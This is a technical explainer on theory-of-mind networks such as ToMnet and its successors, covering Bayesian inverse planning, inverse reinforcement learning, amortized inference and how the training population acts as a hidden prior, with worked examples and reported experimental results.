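# Theory-of-mind networks: learning to infer goals, beliefs and rewards from a few observations of behaviour

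## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

A theory-of-mind network is a neural network that learns from the behaviour of many agents, so that after a few observations of a new agent it can predict what that agent will do next. Some versions can also predict what the agent wants or believes. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such network, ToMnet. In an older approach, which uses no learning, the researcher writes down a model of how agents choose their actions and uses it to infer an agent's likely goals and beliefs from what it does. The networks are meant to approximate the answer that this approach defines.

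Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to recognise that these may differ from one's own. In *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it. An onlooker infers that the person is hungry and was looking for food.

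### A gridworld with four objects

A toy world from the ToMnet experiments introduces the vocabulary. It is an 11-by-11 grid with a few walls and four coloured objects, say blue, pink, green and orange. An agent can step up, down, left or right, or stay put. Stepping onto an object consumes it and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 31 steps.

The *state* is the full situation at one moment, meaning where the walls, objects and agent are. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, here the agent's path through the maze. A *reward function* assigns each state or outcome a number for how much the agent values it. In the gridworld, each agent has its own reward for each object, usually close to 1 for a favourite and close to 0 for the rest. Every agent also loses 0.01 per move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. A *policy* gives the probability that the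 agent takes each action in each state.

Between the reward function and the policy sits the *planner*, the process that turns what an agent values and believes into what it does. The gridworld agents plan by value iteration, which solves the equation

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

Here $V(s)$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state $s$, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards (in this gridworld $\gamma=1$, so there is no discount). The algorithm starts with a guess for the value of every square, recomputes the right-hand side for each one, and repeats until the values stop changing. If the blue object gives a reward of 1 and the other objects give none, a square next to blue has a value of 0.99, a square two steps away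 0.98, and so on. The agent then moves towards squares with higher values. The quantity in the brackets is called $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ now and planning perfectly afterwards.

These agents plan without error. The word "planner" also covers worse ones, with biases, short horizons and slips.

Some agents see only part of the grid, such as a window of 5 by 5 squares around themselves. Under this *partial observability*, an agent has to act on its beliefs about the rest. If the blue and pink objects swap places outside the window, an agent that wants the blue one will keep walking to where it used to be. An onlooker who assumes the agent sees everything will conclude that it wants the pink one.

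### Running the planner in reverse

Planning goes from a goal to actions. Inverse planning goes from actions to a goal, by asking which goal would have made the observed actions likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave the idea its standard form, which is Bayes' rule over goals:

$$P(g\mid s_{1:t},a_{1:t})=\frac{P(g)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi_g(a_k\mid s_k)}{\sum_{g'}P(g')\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi_{g'}(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

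$P(g)$ is the prior, the probability of goal $g$ before the agent has moved, and $\pi_g$ is the policy of an agent with that goal.

Everything now depends on $\pi_g$. A perfect planner never takes a wrong step, so under a perfect-planner model a single detour would rule out the true goal for good. The usual remedy is to assume *Boltzmann rationality*, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

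$$\pi_g(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a')\big)}.$$

At $\beta=0$ the agent moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect planning. Economists call the same formula multinomial logit, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In economists' models, however, the person always chooses the best action, and the choice looks random only because the observer lacks some of the person's information.

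Now shrink the grid to a long corridor with blue at the left end and pink at the right. An agent starts in the middle, and the two goals are equally likely. Suppose it steps towards its goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. (With a move cost of 0.01, a wrong step wastes 0.02, the step itself and the step to undo it, and a $\beta$ of about 69 then gives exactly these odds.) The agent takes three steps left. An agent that wants blue does this with probability $0.8^3=0.512$, and an agent that wants pink with probability $0.2^3=0.008$. The posterior for "left" is therefore

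$$\frac{0.5\times0.512}{0.5\times0.512+0.5\times0.008}=\frac{0.512}{0.520}\approx 98.5\%.$$

Each step left multiplies the odds by four, and a step right would divide them by four again.

The result depends on assumptions about how common each goal is and how reliably agents step towards their goals. If agents that want pink were ten times as common to begin with, the probability of "left" after the same three steps would be about 86%. If instead agents stepped towards their goals with probability 0.6 rather than 0.8, it would be 77%. An observer therefore needs an accurate estimate of how carefully the agent plans to judge how much its steps reveal.

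Baker and colleagues also use the posterior to predict the agent's next action, by averaging over goals, each weighted by its posterior probability. In the corridor, this gives $0.985\times0.8+0.015\times0.2$, or about 79%, for another step left. The observer is therefore much less certain of the next move than of the goal, which has a probability of 98.5%.

People seem to reason in roughly this way, at least about mazes. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animated dots moving across a grid towards one of three lettered objects, and asked them as each dot moved how likely each object was to be the goal. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a short cut to object B. When the dot walked around that wall, participants rated B as less likely. When the dot took the same path around a solid wall, they did not, because there was no better route to B. A version of inverse planning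 in which goals occasionally change correlated at 0.97 with the participants' ratings, and a version with one fixed goal at 0.82. But a crude rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards reached 0.96. The evidence for inverse planning over that rule comes mostly from a small set of trials in which the latest moves were ambiguous and the earlier path was informative. In those trials, people used the earlier path. All these figures measure agreement with human guesses, not accuracy about an agent's goal.

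The fixed-goal model failed by treating detours as the agent's mistakes, because it could not represent a change of goal. It therefore fitted the ratings best with a low $\beta$ of 0.5, against 2.0 for the model with changing goals.

Boltzmann rationality similarly fails to account for systematic planning mistakes. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) adopts it as a widely used model that can handle unsystematic departures from the best plan. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) points out that a Boltzmann agent plans perfectly over every possible state and errs only when it acts. Someone who walks into a dead end because they look only two moves ahead has made a mistake in planning, and may make it every time. An observer using the Boltzmann model will tend to mistake this habit for a preference.

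### Inverse reinforcement learning

A goal is a very simple kind of preference. An agent may like the blue object best, settle for the pink one if the blue one is far away, and hate long walks. To capture all this, the observer has to infer the agent's whole reward function. This problem is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses reinforcement learning, which finds a good policy for a given reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) quotes Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of the problem as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment.

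Their own method is the corridor calculation with a reward function $R$ in place of the goal $g$. They start from a prior over reward functions, score each candidate by how large its $Q$ values are for the actions the agent took, and obtain a posterior. They also proved that a system that has to choose a policy in the same environment, without knowing the true reward function, minimises its expected loss by planning for the *average* reward function under the posterior. An inferred reward can therefore guide action while it is still uncertain, provided the posterior is sound.

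Inferring an agent's reward function gives a posterior over many candidates because many fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. A perfect planner that values blue at 1 and everything else at 0 takes the same paths as one that values blue at 0.9 and pink at 0.1, as long as blue is within reach.

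The method works on problems far larger than toy mazes. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, a team fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

### Why exact inference is slow

To score one candidate reward function, the observer has to solve a planning problem to work out what an agent with that reward would do. Ramachandran and Amir call this "an expensive operation". Planning by value iteration takes many sweeps, and by the general formula in Rawat and Rust, each sweep takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ arithmetic steps for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states. For a maze with 121 squares and five actions, that is about 73,000 steps per sweep, or fewer if the program exploits the fact that each move leads to only one square.

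Four candidate goals need only four planning runs. But if each of the four objects can have ten possible values, there are 10,000 candidate reward functions. Each needs its own run, and all of them have to be run again when the walls move. According to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), the computation needed for exact goal inference is the number of goals times the planning budget per step times the number of steps. In their experiment, observers guessed which English word someone was spelling with lettered blocks, and exact inference had to cover between 145 and 807 words per round. Partial observability requires more computation because the observer must then consider combinations of goals and beliefs. The formula for this in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) also sums over the possible states of the world.

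Much of the literature tries to reduce the computation this inference requires. Ramachandran and Amir search the space of reward functions in small steps, so the best policy for one candidate usually needs only slight changes to suit the next. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that agents plan a little, act, and plan again, which lets the observer extend its simulated plans as it sees new actions. This assumption also accounts for failures and backtracking, and their method outperformed Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on such behaviour.

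Many methods for larger problems alternate between adjusting the reward and recomputing the policy. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as still a major bottleneck. Its algorithm avoids the loop and, in most settings, trains two to three times faster than the fastest alternatives tested. However, it learns from one set of demonstrations, so it must be trained again for a second agent with different preferences.

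### Learning to infer

Theory-of-mind networks move the work to an earlier stage. Imagine simulating a million agents in the corridor, half of them after blue and half after pink. About 256,000 of the blue-seekers and 4,000 of the pink-seekers will begin with three steps left. Show a neural network the first three steps of each agent, ask for the probability that its goal is on the left, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the average penalty

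$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{g,\tau}\big[-\log q_\phi(g\mid\tau)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the observed trajectory and $q_\phi(g\mid\tau)$ is the probability that the network with weights $\phi$ gives to the true goal. For agents that began with three steps left, the answer with the lowest penalty is 256,000 out of 260,000, or 98.5%. This is the Bayesian posterior, and nobody has applied Bayes' rule. If the network has to predict the next action instead of the goal, the best answer is the 79% from before.

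This is *amortized inference*. The designer runs the simulations and trains the network once, and every later inference reuses that work. A new trajectory then needs one pass through the network and no planning. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose this approach because an observer of a live agent has to be fast. They also describe the training as *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. Across thousands of agents, the network acquires a procedure for learning about the next one from little data.

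The 98.5% is correct only for agents like the simulated ones. The network would have learned a different figure from a population with more pink-seekers, or clumsier ones. Training can also require a lot of data. Mao and colleagues cite the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's objection that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant learning that way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

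### An estimate or a forecast

A second observer in the corridor has no notion of goals. It counts the steps in each direction, adds one to each count so that it is never certain, and after three steps left predicts another with 80% probability. Inverse planning gives 79%, so the two observers forecast almost equally well. If someone then swaps blue and pink, the observer that inferred a goal expects the agent to turn round, while the one that counted steps still expects it to go left. Only the observer that inferred a goal could help the agent by bringing it what it wants.

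Rawat and Rust give a real example of the same difference. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that a summary of past purchases could hardly predict what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what car owners value and used the result to simulate the effects of tax rates the country had never tried.

A network trained to predict actions is penalised only for bad predictions. It may learn to represent rewards if that improves its predictions. In the simple gridworld, Rabinowitz and colleagues could read each agent's favourite object from ToMnet's internal summary, even though the method did not require the network to infer rewards. But a network may instead rely on a simpler regularity, and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) repeats a warning that deep networks can solve theory-of-mind tasks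 by such shortcuts. In situations like those seen in training, both kinds of network can make the same predictions. It is therefore important to establish when a theory-of-mind network's output is an estimate of the agent's values sound enough for another system to act on, rather than only a forecast of the agent's next actions.

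## The original network: how ToMnet is built, trained and tested

Each training example for ToMnet concerns a single agent. The network receives a few *past episodes*, in which the agent acts in various mazes, and the beginning of a *current episode* in a new maze. It has to predict what the agent will do next. It receives the whole grid and every action, but not the agent's reward function, policy, field of view or identity. The past episodes can reveal stable traits, such as a favourite object, and the current one can reveal what the agent has already seen and done in the new maze.

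### Three networks in one

Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet from three smaller networks and trained them together. The *character net* $f_\theta$ turns each past episode $\tau_{ij}$ of agent $i$ into a vector and adds the vectors up:

$$e_{\text{char},i}=\sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{past}}} f_\theta(\tau_{ij}).$$

The sum is the *character embedding*. In most of the experiments it has only two or eight numbers, and the rest of the network receives no other information about the agent's past.

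Because the character net sums the vectors from an agent's past episodes, their order doesn't matter, and an agent with no past episodes gets the zero vector. More episodes of the same kind push the sum further from zero. Bayesian evidence accumulates in a similar way. In the corridor, each step left multiplied the odds by four, which adds $\log 4$ to the log odds. Several later networks average the vectors instead, which gives the same result for one episode as for ten identical ones.

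The *mental state net* $g_\phi$ reads the current episode up to the previous step, together with the character embedding:

$$e_{\text{mental},i}=g_\phi\big(\tau_{ik}^{\,0:t-1},\,e_{\text{char},i}\big).$$

Here $k$ labels the current maze. The output is much larger than the character embedding, with 32 numbers for each of the 121 squares, so it can record where things happened. In experiments that test only predictions of an agent's first move in a new maze, this net has no input, so the researchers left it out.

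The *prediction net* combines the current state with both embeddings and makes three predictions. The first is the probability of each of the five possible actions at the next step, $\hat\pi(a\mid s_t,e_{\text{char}},e_{\text{mental}})$. It also gives, for each object, the probability that the agent will consume it before the episode ends. The third prediction is the *successor representation*, which describes where the agent will spend its time:

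$$SR_\gamma(s)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\gamma^{k}\,\mathbb{1}[s_{t+k}=s].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the agent is in square $s$ after $k$ more steps and 0 otherwise, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $Z$ makes the values add up to 1. Suppose an agent is in square A, moves to B and then to C, and the episode ends. With $\gamma=0.5$ the visits have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which gives A 57%, B 29% and C 14%. With $\gamma=0.99$ each square gets about a third. ToMnet predicts the successor representation for $\gamma$ of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, so its forecasts range from the next few steps to the whole remaining route.

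All three nets take the maze as input in the form of a small image, with one channel for the walls, one for each object and one for the agent. Convolutional layers, the standard tool for images, process each time step. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information between steps, then combines the steps of an episode. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose layer sizes that looked sensible and did not tune them.

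### The training loop

In outline, training for the full network goes as follows.

```
repeat 2,000,000 times:
    for each of 16 examples:
        choose an agent from the training population
        take N past episodes of this agent, each in a random maze
        e_char = sum of character_net(episode) over the N episodes

        take another episode of the same agent in a new maze
        choose a random time t in it
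        e_mental = mental_net(steps before t, e_char)

        action, objects, occupancy =
            prediction_net(state at t, e_char, e_mental)

        loss = - log(probability given to the agent's actual action)
               - log(probability given to what happened to each object)
               + cross-entropy between actual and predicted occupancy
    adjust the weights of all three nets to reduce the average loss
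```

The three parts of the loss count equally. Two million batches of 16 examples make 32 million, the figure in Jara-Ettinger's objection about infants.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and observing a new agent changes only the embeddings. Rabinowitz and colleagues call the weights a "general theory of mind" and the embeddings an "agent-specific" one, and compare them to a prior and a posterior. In their simplest test, where agents pick actions at random from fixed probabilities, ToMnet's predictions nearly matched the Bayesian answer, so the comparison is close to literal in that case.

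### Agents with a favourite object

The next agents, which have goals, are the perfect planners from the four-object gridworld. They see the whole maze and differ only in how much they value each object. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these values from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its concentration parameter controls how even the numbers are. With the parameter set to 0.01, as it was here, they are extremely uneven. In about 87% of draws, one object is worth more than 0.99, so the other three together are worth less than the penalty for a single step.

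In one version of the experiment, ToMnet received one complete past episode and then the starting position in a new maze. Its predictions for the next action, the object and the route looked much like what the agents did. In a harder version, ToMnet received only a single state and action from each of 0 to 10 past mazes, for example an agent stepping left when the pink object is to its left and the green one above it.

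The more snapshots ToMnet had, the higher the probability it gave to the agent's true next action. Its predictions were better than chance even with no snapshots, because agents of this kind all behave alike in some places. For example, they move away from corners, and if they can reach only one object, they take it. In one maze, after snapshots that suggested a preference for pink, ToMnet predicted that the agent would generally head for the pink object. But if the agent was in a closed chamber where it could reach only the blue object, ToMnet predicted that it would take blue, because consuming any object ends the episode and so stops the penalties for moving.

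The character embedding in this version has two numbers, so each agent is a point on a plane. Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted 100 agents and coloured each point by the agent's favourite object. The colours fell into separate regions, with the agents for which ToMnet had no snapshots in the centre. The favourite object was just as easy to identify from the embedding when ToMnet had learned to predict only the next action.

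This is good evidence that a network can learn preferences from action prediction alone, but the task was easy with this population of agents. Because one object is worth nearly all the reward, inferring an agent's reward function mostly means identifying which of the four objects it prefers. Every agent also plans perfectly, so agents differ in almost nothing but their favourite object, and a summary needs to contain little else to help predict what they do.

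### Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning

The later agents are also neural networks, and each learned to act by trial and error over more than 100 million steps. An agent gets a reward of 1 for first reaching a subgoal and another 1 for then consuming its favourite object. Consuming any other object earns no reward and ends the episode.

There are three kinds of agent. Blind agents receive only their own last action and reward, which they can remember with an LSTM. Sighted agents without memory see a 5-by-5 window of squares around themselves and react only to what they currently see. Sighted agents with memory have both the window and an LSTM.

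Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 others. For each kind of agent, they trained networks from 33 random seeds and kept the 20 with the highest average reward, ten for training ToMnet and ten for testing it. They then turned each network into four agents by swapping its object inputs, so that an agent that used to go for blue now went for pink. Each group of 120 was therefore less varied than it sounds, since it came from only 30 separately trained networks. The test agents came from different networks than the training agents, but had the same designs and training.

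ToMnet received four full past episodes of each agent and the current episode up to a random moment. To find out what each part contributed, the researchers also trained versions without the character net, the mental state net or both. These are the losses on the test agents, where lower is better.

| What the prediction net receives | Next action | Objects consumed | Successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|
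| Current state only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| State and mental state embedding | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| State and character embedding | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| State and both embeddings | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, but with another agent's character embedding | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

A loss of 0.73 means that ToMnet typically gave the agent's actual next action a probability of about 48%, compared with 33% when it used the current state alone. The character embedding accounted for nearly all of the improvement in predicting which objects the agent would consume. The full network's action loss was 0.72 on the agents it had trained on, so it predicted the actions of new agents almost as well.

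The last row comes from giving the trained network the wrong agent's character embedding. Its action loss rises to 1.69, which is worse than the 1.61 it would get by giving all five actions equal probability. This shows that the network relies on what it has inferred about the individual agent.

ToMnet's maps of where agents would go also differed sensibly between the three kinds, although it never received labels for them. It predicted that blind agents would walk until they hit a wall and then turn, that sighted agents without memory would take whatever object they came across, and that sighted agents with memory would explore and look for the subgoal.

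### Making the embedding readable

With these agents, an embedding of two numbers was no longer enough for good predictions, so the researchers used eight. They found hardly any structure in the resulting embeddings. The loss does not reward clear structure, and a deep prediction net can decode embeddings that lack it.

Their remedy was an *information bottleneck*, which makes the network pay for the information it stores. Instead of a single vector, the character net now outputs a normal distribution for each of the eight dimensions, and the prediction net receives a random sample from it. An extra term in the loss,

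$$\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(e_{\text{char}}\mid\text{past episodes})\,\|\,p(e_{\text{char}})\big),$$

penalises the distance between these distributions $q$ and a standard normal distribution $p$, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a dimension with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. A dimension that stays at the standard normal costs nothing and carries no information about the agent. One with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a distance of about 2.3. The researchers raised $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 during training, so at the end this dimension would add 0.023 to the loss. It is worth using only if it improves the predictions by more than that. They put a similar penalty on the mental state embedding.

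Under this pressure, the network used only four of the eight dimensions. Two separated the three kinds of agent, and two separated the favourite objects. For blind agents, the favourite-object dimensions stayed at the standard normal, correctly reflecting that the network had no information about a favourite, because an agent that cannot see the objects shows no preference among them.

The plots also showed that the sighted agents without memory split into two clusters, which Rabinowitz and colleagues had not expected. They compared ToMnet's predictions for the centres of the clusters and found that the agents in one explored their mazes clockwise and those in the other anti-clockwise. The agents were following walls, a classic way to search a maze without memory, and different networks had settled on the left-hand or right-hand rule during their own training.

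The wall followers show that ToMnet can reveal habits that the agents' builders did not know about. A left-hand and a right-hand wall follower can have the same reward function and differ only in the planner. ToMnet separates them because the difference helps it predict their steps. The character embedding therefore summarises whatever helps predict behaviour, not only preferences. Here habits and preferences happened to fall along different dimensions of the embedding, but the training does not guarantee this.

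### No output for reward

None of ToMnet's three predictions is a reward function. Rabinowitz and colleagues could identify each agent's favourite object from the embedding because they had built the agents and could colour each point by the agent's true preference. To act on the embedding, another system would need the same mapping from embeddings to preferences, and someone would have to build it using agents whose rewards they already knew.

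Of ToMnet's predictions, the object an agent will consume comes closest to a goal. For agents that see everything, plan perfectly and care about one object, it usually is the goal. But a sighted agent without memory may take an object because it came across it, and an agent heavily penalised for each step may take the nearest one. In both cases, ToMnet can correctly predict what the agent will consume, but an assistant that fetched that object would bring the wrong one.

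A case study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) is harsher about ToMnet-N, a later version with an improved architecture and more varied environments. It attributes the network's performance mainly to pattern recognition "rather than true mental state inference". The two may not exclude each other, since the network in the corridor learned only frequencies and still arrived at the correct posterior. It is harder to tell whether the learned pattern still holds when the agents or the mazes change.

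### What later networks changed

ToMnet's results are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still build on the network and use it as a baseline. Two of its successors change how the network processes an agent's past behaviour.

In ToMnet, the character embedding is just one more input to the prediction net. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, gave it more influence. In their network, Trait-ToM, an additional network converts the embedding into the weights of two layers of the prediction net:

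$$h=\sigma\big(W_1 f(s,e_{\text{mental}})+b_1\big),\qquad e_{\text{pred}}=W_2h+b_2,$$

where $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ all depend on the agent's past behaviour, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. These are called *fast weights*, because they change with every agent while ordinary weights stay fixed after training. Each agent in effect gets its own prediction network.

The test world has keys and doors in four colours, and each agent has to bring the key of its preferred colour to the matching door. The 32 types of agent differ in preferred colour, field of view and search strategy. Some wander at random, and others guess where an object is and go there to check. At each step, the observer predicts the agent's action and whether its current intention is to find something, go somewhere or pick something up. For the agents that check their guesses, Trait-ToM got the intention right 82.1%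 of the time and ToMnet 75.9%. Their accuracy at predicting actions was within a percentage point of each other, which is less than the variation between training runs.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained both networks on one type of agent at a time, never returning to earlier types, because a real observer may not meet a well-mixed population. In the harder of two orders, accuracy on intentions fell to 54.6% for Trait-ToM and 46.6% for ToMnet. Fast weights helped, but both networks scored more than 27 points lower than when trained on a mixture of types, a much larger difference than the 8 points between them. Unlike the original ToMnet, both networks also trained on labels for each agent's preferred colour and intentions.

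In a further test, an assistant used the networks' predictions to decide when to tell an agent what to do. Agents helped by either network succeeded more often than unaided agents, and those helped by Trait-ToM succeeded most often. The inferences did guide action in this test, using goals that the network had learned from labels.

A single vector also has little room for details from long ago. In *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) added an external memory that stores every step of the past episodes separately. To make a prediction, their network, ToMMY, picks the ten moments of the current episode that most resemble the present situation and uses them to look up similar moments in the memory.

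They tested it in a row of rooms where the observer can see only the room the agent is in. The agent picks up a ball of its preferred colour in the first room and then walks past balls of other colours. ToMMY predicted the preferred colour better than ToMnet did, including when the current episode had five rooms instead of the three used in training. Its lookups concentrated on the first room, especially the moment when the agent picked up the ball. Even with memory, the networks learned to predict the rare action of picking something up only when the researchers rebalanced the training data to include more examples of it.

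### Larger maps

*HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the small gridworlds with a map of a real university campus. The map has 3,185 locations, and 100 simulated pedestrians take shortest paths across it to their destinations. The network has three layers of hidden variables, which it fills in one after another. The researchers named the layers after beliefs, desires and intentions.

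The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and at most 2. After a quarter of the path, HiVAE scored 0.104 and ToMnet 0.858. After 95% of it, they scored 0.102 and 0.718.

There are reasons for caution about this large advantage. HiVAE's score hardly changes as the path unfolds, although the start of a shortest path fits many destinations and the end fits few. The test paths also came from the same 100 pedestrians as the training paths. HiVAE has no character embedding, so it treats all agents alike, whereas ToMnet adapts to each new one. Doering and colleagues call the results preliminary and acknowledge that nothing ties the three layers to actual beliefs, desires or intentions.

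Much the same team tried to fix that last problem in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026). They trained a network on the simulated agents' true preferences and beliefs, and had it predict destinations from the current path and its estimates of those preferences and beliefs. For new agents halfway along their path, its first choice among 24 destinations was right 36.1% of the time. Inverse planning, with a movement model well suited to the simulator, was right 40.4% of the time.

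### Observers that take part

ToMnet observes other agents without acting itself, but in newer work the observer is often a member of a team. For example, *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that recognises a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, to choose among several ready-made policies in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

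*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) connects a version of ToMnet to a planner in the same game. The observer sees only what its own cook can see. Its character and mental state embeddings go into a diffusion model, a network that refines random noise step by step, here into a plan for the whole team. The cook follows the plan until events depart too far from it, then makes a new one.

This ToMnet does predict something about rewards. The teammates' reward functions are weighted sums of features such as putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup, and the network predicts whether each weight is positive, negative or zero. It was trained on the true weights. The predicted signs show what a teammate likes and dislikes but not how much, so the correct output is the same for a weight of 1 and a weight of 10.

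Sequeira and colleagues paired the cook with teammates of seven types, all of which had appeared in training. The team averaged 23.5 points per game (a soup is worth 20) when the cook had four past episodes of its teammate. It averaged 14.2 when the planner knew only the cook's own role, and 10.9 when it had neither the role nor the past episodes. Two agents that had trained together averaged 42.0.

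The advantage largely disappeared when the cook had no past episodes and had to learn about its teammate during the game. The team then earned 12.5 points with the embeddings, 14.2 with only the cook's own role and 10.6 with neither. The difference between 12.5 and 10.6 was not statistically significant. The average probability the network gave to the teammate's correct type rose during the game but never passed 0.89, whereas with past episodes the network had identified the type almost with certainty from the start. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the planner did worse because it had always trained with four past episodes and with teammates that already knew how to work together.

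## The training population as a hidden prior

Like ToMCAT's planner, every theory-of-mind network depends on its training examples. These come from a *training population*, a distribution of agents and environments that plays the same role as the prior $P(g)$ in inverse planning. An inverse planner's prior is written explicitly in the program, whereas a network's is spread over its weights, and the designer may never have thought of the training population as a prior.

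### Why log loss leads to the Bayesian answer

Let $\theta$ stand for everything that distinguishes one agent from another, such as its rewards and its way of planning, and let $P(\theta)$ be the share of such agents in the training population. The network receives a history $h$, which contains the past episodes, the current episode so far and the current state. It then gives each possible next action $a$ a probability $q(a\mid h)$. Its average log loss is

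$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\sum_h P(h)\sum_a P(a\mid h)\,\big[-\log q(a\mid h)\big],$$

where $P(a\mid h)$ is how often agents in the population take action $a$ after history $h$, with all agents pooled. The agent's identity $\theta$ has dropped out, because the loss depends only on what agents did. For a single history, the inner sum equals

$$-\sum_a P(a\mid h)\log P(a\mid h)\;+\;\sum_a P(a\mid h)\log\frac{P(a\mid h)}{q(a\mid h)}.$$

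The network has no influence on the first term. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if $q$ equals $P$ and positive otherwise. The lowest possible loss therefore belongs to a network that outputs the pooled frequency for every history. By the ordinary rules of probability, this frequency is

$$P(a\mid h)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid h),\qquad P(\theta\mid h)\propto P(\theta)\,P(h\mid\theta).$$

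This is the *posterior predictive*, the average of all agents' policies weighted by each agent's probability given the observations. In the corridor, it was the 79% probability of another step left.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues, including Rabinowitz, make this argument for sequence prediction in general in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). In their account, the processes that generate the training data become the trained system's hypotheses. The argument also works if the network has to output a hidden quantity, such as the goal, instead of the next action. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues took a similar approach in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (2025), training transformers on simulated data. For several standard statistical models, these networks produced posteriors similar in quality to those from slow sampling methods.

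One of the three conditions for this result is that the network has enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive. A character embedding with too few dimensions may be unable to encode everything that matters about an agent.

The network also needs enough training on enough agents. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) points out that the loss on a finite training set is lowest when the network reproduces the frequencies in that set. A large network trained on 50 agents could therefore learn a prior that includes only those 50.

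Finally, the new agents must come from the same distribution as the training agents. For histories that never occur in training, $P(h)$ is zero and the loss does not constrain the output. Ortega and colleagues note that predictions for these histories depend on how the network generalises.

When the conditions hold, a trained network can closely match Bayesian inference. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 LSTM cells on sequences of tosses from coins with different unknown biases. If every bias is equally common, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses so far plus two. The network's internal states formed a lattice that closely resembled a table of heads and tails counts. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared such networks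 with exact Bayesian agents on several prediction and decision tasks. The two kinds of agent behaved alike, and one could approximately simulate the other's computation.

The observer in the corridor that only counted steps used the coin formula too, and after three steps left it gave an 80% chance of another. It also has a hidden prior, because its forecasts are exactly right for a population in which every tendency to step left, from 0 to 100%, is equally common.

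### The same action from two species

Experiments with random agents show how much the training population matters to ToMnet. Each agent picks among five actions with fixed probabilities, which Rabinowitz and colleagues drew from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration $\alpha$. They called all agents with the same $\alpha$ a species. At $\alpha=0.01$ nearly every agent repeats one action almost all the time, while at $\alpha=3$ agents mix all five. They trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each species.

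For these agents the posterior predictive has a simple form. If an agent has taken action $a$ in $n_a$ of $N$ observations, the probability that it does so next is

$$P(a\mid h)=\frac{\alpha+n_a}{5\alpha+N}.$$

| Observations so far | $\alpha=0.01$ | $\alpha=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One step left | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Five steps left | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The table gives the probability of another step left. One observation makes the forecast nearly certain for the first species but hardly changes it for the second. The trained ToMnets' predictions came close to these values.

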